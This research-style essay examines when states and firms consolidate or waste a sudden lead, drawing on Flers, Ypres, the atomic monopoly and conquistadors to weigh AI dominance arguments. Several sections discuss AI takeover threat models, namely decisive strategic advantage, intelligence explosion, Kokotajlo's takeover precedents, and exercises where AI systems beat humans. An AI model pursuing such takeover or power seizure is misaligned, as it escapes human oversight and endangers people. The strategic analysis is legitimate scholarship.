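# Whether Actors Consolidate a Sudden AI Capability Advantage or Fail to Exploit It

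## What a sudden capability advantage is and what consolidating it requires

States, armed forces and companies that gain a temporary technological lead do not always benefit from it. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best navy in the world at using battleships, and it first planned to use carriers to launch spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) uses the case to warn militaries against taking their superiority for granted.

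In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, an American-led coalition with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights defeated an Iraqi army at least as large as itself in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses these figures to show how much advantage a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can give. The coalition's crews had also trained with their equipment, and its commanders had a plan for using it. An actor that suddenly pulled ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could exploit its lead as the coalition did, or fail to.

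A sudden capability advantage is a lead in what an actor can do that appears faster than rivals can match or counter it. The window is the time from when the lead appears until it is lost to imitation, countermeasures or sabotage. An actor presses the advantage when it uses the lead to try to gain something before the window closes. It consolidates the advantage when the gain lasts after rivals have caught up. For example, many armies now own guided bombs like those the US-led coalition used to help drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and Kuwait is still independent. An actor stalls when it holds a lead, or wins a first success with it, but gains nothing lasting. Germany stalled at Ypres in 1915, when its chlorine gas opened a gap in the Allied line that its troops could not exploit.

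### From a laboratory result to a lasting gain

Suppose a company trains a model that finds software flaws much faster than any other model. The balance of power between the company's home country and a rival state hasn't changed yet. Someone with authority first has to decide to use the model, and against whom. The next step is fielding, which means giving the capability to trained users who can rely on it in real operations. A cyber agency, for example, has to install the model on its own secure computers, test it, and teach its operators when to trust the output.

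With that done, the operators can win a first success, such as access to the rival's military supply network. The access is of little use unless the agency has a reserve of operators and computing power to follow it up before the defenders notice and close the holes. The agency then has to hold the result. The access will end with the next round of repairs, but a concession the rival made in the meantime may last.

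Fielding is often the slow step, though not always. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, described an exception from Ukraine in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk. An elite pilot of a small attack drone might hit the target 70 to 75% of the time, and an average pilot perhaps 15 to 20%, partly because jamming cuts the signal during the final approach. Software that recognises the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres raises the rate above 80% after about half an hour of training. The AI thus removes most of the training that would otherwise delay fielding. Joshi's figures come from talks with operators and developers, so they are indicative at best.

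Different actors usually own different parts of the chain. Companies build the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Intelligence agencies and armed services have the operators, the targets and the legal authority to act against a foreign state. Governments and legislatures set the budgets and decide about war. Horowitz noted in a 2018 article that private firms and universities were advancing the field, and that some of them, including DeepMind, refused to work with militaries. A US lead can therefore mean that a company in California has an advantage that the air force does not. Horowitz, who has since served in the Pentagon, told Schneider of a fear that American companies will lead the world in breakthroughs while their government lags in adopting them, and that China will reach them later but adopt them faster.

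### The window rule

A simple piece of accounting, devised for this report and not taken from the literature, ties these steps to the clock. An actor can consolidate a lead only if

*time to field + time to follow up < window*

The time available to consolidate a lead starts when the lead appears, and fielding time includes the time spent deciding. Suppose rivals will match or counter a lead after six months, and following up a first success takes three. If fielding takes two months, the actor needs five months in all and has one to spare. If fielding takes eighteen months, the actor needs twenty-one, and following up faster would not help because the lead will have been gone for a year before the first trained user can rely on the system.

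Whether a slow leader has enough time depends on what the six months measure. Commentators usually quote the gap between two laboratories' models, but a rival also needs time to field its model. If the rival gets an equal model six months later and needs another eighteen months to field it, it catches up in month 24, and the slow leader, which needs twenty-one months, still has enough time. If the rival can field its model in four months, it catches up in month 10, and the slow leader is too late. The second case illustrates Horowitz's fear about China. Countermeasures shorten the window further, since a defender can repair the software flaw without a model of its own.

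The rule gives a necessary condition but far from a sufficient one, partly because an actor may be unwilling to use its advantage. The United States had an atomic monopoly for four years, ample time by most estimates, but did not use it to force a settlement on the Soviet Union.

It also ignores the size of the lead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three interventions as failures. (Iraq is arguable, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government it targeted.) A more extreme case in the same essay is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have repelled every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because no state has much to gain there, as Mateusz concedes, and any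 state could conquer the island if it were willing to kill people. But the example does show that the lead an actor needs depends on what it wants and what it is willing to do to get it.

Finally, the rule omits feedback. It treats the window as fixed, but a lead in AI may help an actor do AI research faster, which could lengthen the window while the actor is still fielding the capability. Most of the disagreement about AI starts from this possibility.

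### First-mover, strategic and economic advantage

Writers on AI use several terms for being ahead, and these imply very different advantages. The most modest is first-mover advantage, a time-limited benefit from having a capability before others do. Business researchers long used the term for firms that enter a market early. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applies it to an early and temporary lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure.

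A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme kind of capability advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and in other respects, so large that the project holding it could achieve "complete world domination". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one. This process, in which AI speeds up AI research, is called an intelligence explosion. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later argued that the process might take days or hours. In 2005, Bostrom wrote about the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the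 top. In *Superintelligence*, a decisive strategic advantage would allow a project to create one.

Speed matters so much in this tradition because it determines how many projects compete. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, but if this takes years, several projects will advance at the same time. Pimpale thinks today's language models are evidence for months or years, which makes a decisive lead less likely than it looked when Bostrom wrote.

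Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it, and took the American atomic monopoly as the nearest precedent, according to the summary of his argument in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Pimpale combines the two, saying an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Pimpale reasons that a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts. This definition is sensible if the aim is to list realistic dangers, but it treats the decision to use an advantage as part of having one, which hides one of the steps at which an actor can fail to exploit a lead.

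Sytsma's term "decisive economic advantage" describes a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to exercise it. It refers to an economy in which AI capability, its deployment and the investment it pays for reinforce one another, widening the income gap until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The initial lead may be quite small, and no intelligence explosion is necessary. The concept is also narrower than Bostrom's. In a shorter essay of the same title, Sytsma notes that the underlying model traces income gaps, not military or geopolitical power.

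### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines by what people expect advanced AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, the leading actor's advantage grows faster than rivals can catch up, and the leader uses it to build weapons that easily disarm its opponents. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance. Under the third doctrine, humanity loses control of AI systems altogether. Many experts hedge between these positions.

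Aschenbrenner states the dominance view most boldly. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, could give as large an advantage as the coalition's technology gave it against Iraq in the Gulf War. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months" might be enough. *Situational Awareness* allows that science may have unknown limits and that there may be "many frictions that could slow things down", but Aschenbrenner thinks an advantage well short of godlike would be enough. But the Gulf War is a weaker precedent than he suggests, because the coalition's forces had already fielded their better weapons, while an actor with better models would still have to turn them into weapons and field them.

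*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues more carefully that a short lead could be enough. It assumes that AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo judged that at several points in the industrial era, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. Gaps of that size are common between technology projects. Kokotajlo therefore estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over, even without a sudden jump.

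Kokotajlo later corrected this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks sharply. So when progress speeds up, both the lead an actor needs and the lead it has get shorter. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably get far enough ahead.

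The same review describes a partial agreement with Paul Christiano, the researcher whose picture of gradual change Kokotajlo had started from. Christiano granted that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but he did not believe a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight a government if it can capture one, for instance through lobbying.

Horowitz doubts the dominance view for other reasons. In the 2018 article, he describes AI as an enabler like electricity or the combustion engine, with no single military use. Because commercial firms drive its development, he expects it to spread quickly and give early users little first-mover advantage. The benefit would go to whoever reorganises around it. He adds that early movers would gain more if the most useful military applications had no civilian equivalent, or if computing costs shut out all but the richest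 countries. The article covers only narrow systems built for one task, unlike the frontier models of 2026.

In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz applied the argument to general AI. He said the dominance view assumes that capability jumps at a single moment, and that it treats a technical breakthrough as the same thing as government adoption. A sceptic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that China trails the United States in AI, but not by years.

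In terms of the window rule, Horowitz expects long fielding times and short windows, and Aschenbrenner expects the reverse. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely, because superhuman hacking might shut down an opponent's forces. That would cut fielding time to almost nothing. Horowitz told Schneider that people overrate such "magic cyber weapons". His example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It was perhaps the most successful attack of its kind, and it required an enormous operation.

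## Deciding whether and when to use the advantage

### When to use a capability that may not last

The makers of the Stuxnet worm had to decide when to use it. The worm relied on four unpatched software flaws, and it would stop working if they were fixed. Iran might notice an attack and fix them, but if the attackers waited, someone else might find the flaws first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this choice, adapted from Axelrod's earlier work on military surprise. The model also fits many advantages outside computing.

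The model moves in steps of, say, a year. The stealth of a capability, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Its persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Each year the owner sees the stakes of the moment, *s*. These may be very high in a war and low in a quiet year. The owner knows how often high stakes come up but not when they will. The best policy is therefore to pick a threshold, *T*, and use the capability whenever the stakes are at least that high. The value of the capability, *V*, is then

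*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV*

Here *Pr(s ≥ T)* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G(T)* is the average gain when they do. The discount, *w*, expresses how much less a later gain is worth. With *w* = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today. The first half of the equation covers a year in which the owner acts, takes the gain, and still has the capability afterwards with probability *S*. The second half covers a year of waiting, which brings no gain but leaves the capability intact with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

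*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]*

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, a discount of 0.9, and stealth (*S*) equal to half of persistence (*P*). Suppose a capability decays fast, with *P* = 0.1 and *S* = 0.05. An owner who uses it at once, whatever the stakes, gains 3.5 on average from that use, so *V* is 3.5 / (0.91 + 0.045), or about 3.66. For an owner who waits for a six, *V* is only 1.09, because the capability will probably stop working before a six comes up.

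If a capability does not decay until its owner uses it, with *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.5, using it at once is worth 3.5 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 6.36. Waiting for a four or better, which has a chance of one half and an average gain of 5, raises *V* to 2.5 / (0.1 + 0.225), or 7.69. But holding out for a six lowers *V* to 5.71, less than using the capability at once, so an owner can wait too long even when the capability does not decay.

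The equation gives a simpler rule, which is that the owner should act when the stakes, *s*, are greater than *w(P − S)V*, the future value that acting now puts at risk. This threshold is about 3.5 for the durable capability, so the owner should use it for stakes of four or more. The threshold for the perishable capability is less than 0.2, so the owner should use it whatever the stakes.

Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who can use the capability again has little reason to hold it back. Waiting is more worthwhile when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable capability should wait for a 16 or a 32.

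Axelrod and Iliev think that Stuxnet fits the model. The worm relied on four software flaws and could stop working once they were fixed, its designers had hidden it well, and the stakes were high, so early use made sense. It escaped detection for 17 months and disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. But it probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by only about six months, so the attack brought little lasting gain even though it was well timed.

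Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China then controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, and importing countries began to invest in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a durable capability for a small gain and could not use it the same way again. They were wrong on the second point, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, and again won concessions. Importers had noticed the danger fifteen years earlier but still had not built enough mines and refineries. The capability had more stealth than Axelrod and Iliev estimated, which suggests that such values are hard to estimate in advance.

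The model also applies to AI that finds software flaws. In the early 2010s, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, so an attacker could store one quite safely. Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing market in such flaws to lead more people to search for them, which would reduce persistence and push owners to strike earlier. AI that searches quickly should have the same effect. An agency with a stockpile of secret flaws might then have to choose between using them in a minor dispute and losing them.

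But the model has only one player, as Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge, and that player's capability never improves. A real lead may grow while its owner waits, because factories make more of the new weapon and crews learn to use it.

### The first tanks at Flers

The British army faced that version of the problem in 1916. It first used tanks on 15 September, two and a half months into the Battle of the Somme, near the village of Flers. *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916* describes an attack by twelve divisions on a 12 km front. Spartacus Educational's *Tank Attacks* counts 59 tanks in France, 49 of them in good working order. Of those 49, 17 broke down on the way to the start line, leaving 32. The infantry took Flers and advanced more than a mile, but they did not break through.

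Several people had wanted to wait before using tanks. Winston Churchill, who had championed the tank, hoped to hold it back until there were about a thousand and then win a great battle by surprise, according to the journalist Charles Repington (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*). Colonel Ernest Swinton, another of the tank's pioneers, objected to using tanks in small numbers. The staff of Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander, also advised waiting for a mass attack.

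Haig went ahead. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* describes him as confident in the tank and eager to use it, and mentions French pressure to draw German forces away from Verdun. Spartacus Educational, however, says he doubted the tank and turned to it after other attacks had failed. In the model's terms, Haig thought he had rolled a six, as his headquarters believed that the Germans were close to collapse and that one more push before winter might break them. The Spectator (1956) defended the decision on these grounds.

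Critics say Haig revealed a secret weapon to gain a few villages. According to the National Army Museum, some tank officers later agreed, feeling that the army had used too few tanks with hastily trained men and had wasted the surprise.

Haig's defenders answer that nobody could have planned the great surprise attack without trying the tank first. Most of his immediate subordinates had not heard of tanks until the month before, as an article on Oxford University Press's blog points out, and coordinating them with infantry, artillery and aircraft took experience no one had. History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* adds that the designers learned from the battle, and that the tanks' poor showing may have lulled the German command into delaying its own tank programme.

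Later events mostly support the defenders. Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design during the war. The British were still able to surprise the Germans at Cambrai in November 1917, and even then they had fewer than 500 tanks, so waiting for Churchill's thousand would have taken well over a year. The critics treated secrecy and the lead as the same thing, but after Flers revealed the tank, Britain kept its lead in building tanks and gained some of the experience it needed to use them. The critics are right that Haig could not have won a breakthrough with 32 unreliable machines, and using them at Flers is much easier to defend as a trial than as the decisive blow he hoped for.

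### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, but for most of those four years it had very few. One of the two series below comes from a table that the US Department of Energy released in 1993. The other comes from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The series may differ partly because they count warheads at different points in the year.

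| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 |

Even these numbers overstate the arsenal's strength. In April 1947 it probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. President Harry Truman "looked grim and gray" on learning the state of the stockpile that year, according to a witness in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and needed specially modified B-29 bombers to carry them. The military history wiki on Fandom counts 46 of these bombers from the wartime programme and its immediate successors, and 19 more after that.

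The Soviet Union had a large army in the middle of Europe. Western planners estimated that it had about 175 divisions, while the US Army had shrunk to about ten. Historians have since found that many of the Soviet divisions were badly under strength, but American leaders had to decide using the higher figure. They assumed that if they bombed Soviet cities, the Red Army would occupy Western Europe.

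American Diplomacy reports that military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. By either count, the United States reached that number in 1951. In the window rule's terms, fielding alone took about six years, while the window lasted four.

Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. Calls for preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to compel peace,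 and the government disowned the speech. Truman told the country a few days later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Truman's government tried to trade its atomic lead for permanent international control. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system was working.

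Five days later, the Soviet government proposed the reverse order, which was to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. If the Soviet Union accepted inspection and the American plan later broke down, it would have lost years of work on its own bomb, while the Americans would still know how to build theirs. The American plan passed the UN's atomic energy commission in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but was never adopted.

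The monopoly did bring some gains. It let the United States bring most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning. Those planes could not carry atomic bombs, but they were a reminder of others that could. The blockade failed, and in the spring of 1949 the Western countries founded NATO and a West German state. All of these gains lasted after the Soviet Union built its own bomb, so by the definition of consolidation the monopoly was not simply a stall. It is harder to say how much the bomb contributed to them, because the Soviet Union was exhausted after the war, and American economic aid and the Berlin airlift also mattered. The monopoly did not stop the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or deter Stalin from starting the blockade.

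### Three explanations for American restraint

One explanation, convincing for the years up to 1948, is that the United States could not have forced a settlement. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but thought this would neither force a surrender nor stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. Bluffing would also have been difficult, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed figures on the production of bomb material to Soviet intelligence.

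But inability cannot fully explain American restraint. By 1951 the United States had the 400 bombs its planners had asked for, and the Soviet Union had only a small arsenal and no good way to deliver it to American cities. The United States still did not attack, even though it was losing soldiers to a Soviet ally in Korea.

That makes unwillingness look more important. Truman told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. NSC-68, the major review of American strategy in April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it for moral and practical reasons. It predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that the attack would probably not bring surrender. These reasons are difficult to separate. Nobody ever offered Truman the prospect of a quick and almost bloodless victory, and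 a president who expected one might have had fewer scruples.

The last explanation is that American leaders did not know how long their lead would last. Estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to get the bomb ranged from three or four years, according to the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant, to twenty, according to Groves. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the government overestimated the persistence of its lead, and an owner who does that will wait too long. The American arsenal was also growing fast, so every year of delay seemed to improve the country's position.

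Not knowing when the monopoly would end probably encouraged delay, for instance in building up the stockpile. It does not explain the restraint after August 1949, when everyone knew that the monopoly was over and that American superiority would shrink. Inability best explains the early years, and unwillingness the later ones. The uncertain deadline made both easier to accept.

### Actors who pressed a narrow lead

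Other actors have exploited much smaller advantages. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by Kokotajlo, cites three of them as evidence against the assumption that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and two years later his side captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured the emperor. Between 1507 and 1511, Afonso de Albuquerque attacked Hormuz and captured Goa and Malacca, key ports of the Indian Ocean trade, with at most a few thousand men. All three had better weapons than their opponents, but the gap was far smaller than that between an atomic bomb and a rifle.

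The most common objection is that disease was the main reason for European success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac along with much of the population. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that disease cannot be the main reason, because it did not help the Portuguese in Asia. This only partly answers the objection, because Afonso, who had the least help from disease, also conquered the least. He took ports and left the large inland states alone.

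The local allies are at least as important. By the essay's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side. One could equally describe the fall of the Aztecs as a revolt by Tlaxcala and its neighbours with Spanish help. Kokotajlo thinks this supports the argument, since an actor who can turn its opponents against each other does not need to outmatch all of them. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them as well. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports having read more of the history and still holding the same view.

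The three successes are also a selected sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons, and four of them survived, but nobody uses that expedition as a precedent for takeover. The successes show that a small lead can be enough under favourable conditions, but not how often it is enough.

Still, comparing Cortés with Truman is useful as evidence about will. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba and faced prosecution if he went home with nothing. His men had come for a share of the plunder. If the expedition failed, Spain would lose a few hundred adventurers, and the Aztecs could not retaliate against Spain. Truman had much more power, but he could have lost Western Europe if an attack failed, and waiting would not ruin him. An actor with a narrow lead may be more willing to gamble than one with a wide lead if it has less to lose.

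### Nuclear retaliation

Any state that gains a sudden lead today has to consider what a nuclear-armed rival would do before accepting defeat. To force a settlement, the leading state would have to be able to disarm its rival, or convince the rival that it could.

Even a highly reliable means of disabling a rival's nuclear weapons could leave the rival able to strike back. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the leader's new capability can disable each one with 99% reliability, independently of the rest. On average three weapons survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. With 99.9% reliability, the chance of complete success rises to 74%, which still leaves about one chance in four that at least one weapon survives. Real failures would not be independent. A cyber attack on the rival's command system might disable every weapon or none, but success would then depend on a single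 operation that the leader could never fully rehearse.

Aschenbrenner in effect replies that superintelligence could make such an operation reliable. That may be true, but the leader would also need to know that the operation was reliable, whereas Truman's advisers could at least count their bombs. A rival that fears losing its deterrent can also put its forces on higher alert, give local commanders authority to launch, or attack before the leader is ready.

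A country with an AI lead can hardly dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival on a matter for which the rival would risk nuclear war. It can still use its AI lead to gain an edge in trade, spying, bargaining, or wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

### What players do with a lead in AI strategy games

No government has yet had to decide what to do with an overwhelming lead in AI, so several groups have people role-play the decision. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed technology tree. The facilitators then reveal and resolve all the moves together, and track each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

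*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. As well as racing, players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which proved difficult to maintain. Racing made the situation less stable, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of the game.

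The reflections of three senior facilitators are thin evidence about how a real leader would behave. The designers built the game mainly to teach, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They also wrote the technology tree, so their own beliefs help determine how much a lead helps in the game.

A RAND exercise comes closer to the choice Truman faced. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches human abilities, within 12 months. Then an American company asked for government support, saying it had just reached AGI. Participants who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, including steps that bypassed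 normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the company's lead would last. In 1948, American leaders agreed on what an atomic bomb was, but they also had difficulty judging how much time they had.

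The six runs are part of a larger series. Rich Girven says RAND's team has run 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Each session lasts about two hours, and participants can recommend a dangerous policy without facing the consequences.

Researchers have also had AI models play out simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one side was always the aggressor, and it won 10 of the 18 games between different models. The paper calls this a "modest but consistent advantage", but 18 games are too few to support that claim, because the aggressor would win ten or more about 41% of the time even if the sides were evenly matched. The result also concerns the benefit of taking the initiative rather than of having a better capability.

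One participant described two tabletop exercises in the AI Futures series that ended very differently. In the first, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause in AI development, and the human players won easily. In the second, the cautious and competent government was China's, which had much less leverage over the race, and the AI systems won easily. The organisers set each government's attitude before play began, so the exercises show what could happen if a leader were willing to hold back, but not whether a real leader would be.

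## Reserves to follow up an initial success

Even an actor that decides to press its advantage can stall, as armies did repeatedly in the First World War. They could break into a defended line with a new weapon but could rarely get beyond it before the defender recovered.

### Why a breakthrough needs a second force

Suppose an infantry division captures the enemy's trenches by noon. It has lost many men and used up most of its ammunition. Its companies are mixed together, and shellfire has cut the telephone lines to headquarters. If it advances much further, it will be beyond the range of its own artillery. It can probably hold the trenches but not do much else.

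The defender is falling back towards its own railways, depots and guns. Its commanders send whatever troops they have to the gap, and a few battalions with machine guns can stop tired attacking infantry. The outcome therefore depends on whose fresh troops reach the gap first.

Suppose the attacker's reserve is 10 km behind the gap and crosses the broken ground at 2 km an hour, so it arrives after five hours. A defending division 60 km away takes two hours to board its trains and two hours to travel, so it arrives an hour earlier despite starting six times as far away. If the attacker had kept its reserve 4 km closer, the reserve would have arrived after three hours, before the defenders, but the attacker would have had to bring those troops forward before anyone knew whether the attack would work.

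A lead can have two time limits. Rivals may need months to copy or counter a new weapon, but the gap it opens in their defenses on a particular day may close within hours.

### Chlorine at Ypres

The Allied line around the Belgian town of Ypres bulged into German-held ground. In the spring of 1915 German engineers installed 5,730 cylinders, holding about 149 tonnes of chlorine, along some 6 km of the bulge's northern side, then waited for a suitable wind. The German official history, translated in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007), describes what followed almost hour by hour.

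Two army corps were to attack early on 22 April, take the high ground around the village of Pilkem, and if possible go on to the Yser Canal and Ypres. The only sizable force available to exploit a success was part of the 43rd Reserve Division. The morning was too calm for gas, so the commanders postponed the attack until 6 p.m., less than two hours before sunset.

The gas cloud drifted into two French divisions, and many of the soldiers fled. History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915* puts the gap at 8,000 yards, or about 7 km. German infantry followed the gas at 6.15 p.m. In the centre, the 52nd Reserve Division met no resistance and reached its objective near Pilkem at 6.40. It halted there because the divisions on either side had fallen behind. To the east, Langemarck held out until 7, and to the west the gas had partly failed and the attackers took heavy losses.

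The Germans had some troops in reserve. One brigade moved up to Pilkem, where the 52nd pushed a little further south, and another came forward from a forest late in the evening. But by about 9.30 the two divisions east of the canal had orders to hold their positions until morning. They and their neighbours had captured 1,800 unwounded French soldiers and 51 guns. Only weak Allied forces stood in the gap.

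The Allies used the night better. The British commander, Sir John French, reported in *Sir John French on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) that he sent a cavalry corps and an infantry division to the west of Ypres and put other reserves on notice. Meanwhile, Canadian troops counter-attacked and helped form a new line. On 23 April the German army commander raised his aims and ordered an advance towards Poperinghe, a town well to the west. One of his two corps thought from the outset that it lacked the troops for this. By 26 April the Germans had reports of two fresh Allied corps east of Ypres. Further gas attacks, against soldiers with improvised masks, gained little. The British shortened their line in early May, but the Germans never took Ypres.

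### Why Germany had so few reserves at Ypres

Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army at the time, wrote in his memoirs (1919) that the surprise had been very great but that "the necessary reserves were not ready". Historians disagree about why the reserves were not ready.

According to Robson, Falkenhayn wanted the attack to cover the transfer of eleven divisions to the Russian front and to test the gas. The official history gives the same reasons and adds that he hoped to get the gas attack over with so that he could move the attacking corps elsewhere too. On this reading, the attack at Ypres was a diversion that achieved far more than it was meant to.

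Another explanation is that Falkenhayn did not believe in the weapon. In 1931 General Ilse, who had been chief of staff of the army at Ypres, recalled asking him for one extra division to follow up the gas. Falkenhayn refused because he was short of troops, doubted that the gas would work, and did not want a division to stand idle for weeks until the wind changed. The archives held no record of this conversation, and Ilse had a reputation to protect. But the story fits Falkenhayn's other decisions. His headquarters also refused to use gas in the coming offensive against Russia because it did not want to depend on the weather.

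The German division that got furthest reached its objective in 25 minutes and stopped because it had no support on its flanks, so fear can't explain the most important halt. Fear of their own gas may still have cost the Germans some time. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* describes infantry in primitive respirators walking warily through the gap, afraid of traps. According to the official history, some units near Langemarck may have been slow to follow the cloud.

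The official history attributes the failure mainly to approaching darkness. A dawn attack would have given the Germans more time, but Allied reserves would have had the same daylight to march in. The history was written by former staff officers, who may have found it easier to blame the darkness than the high command.

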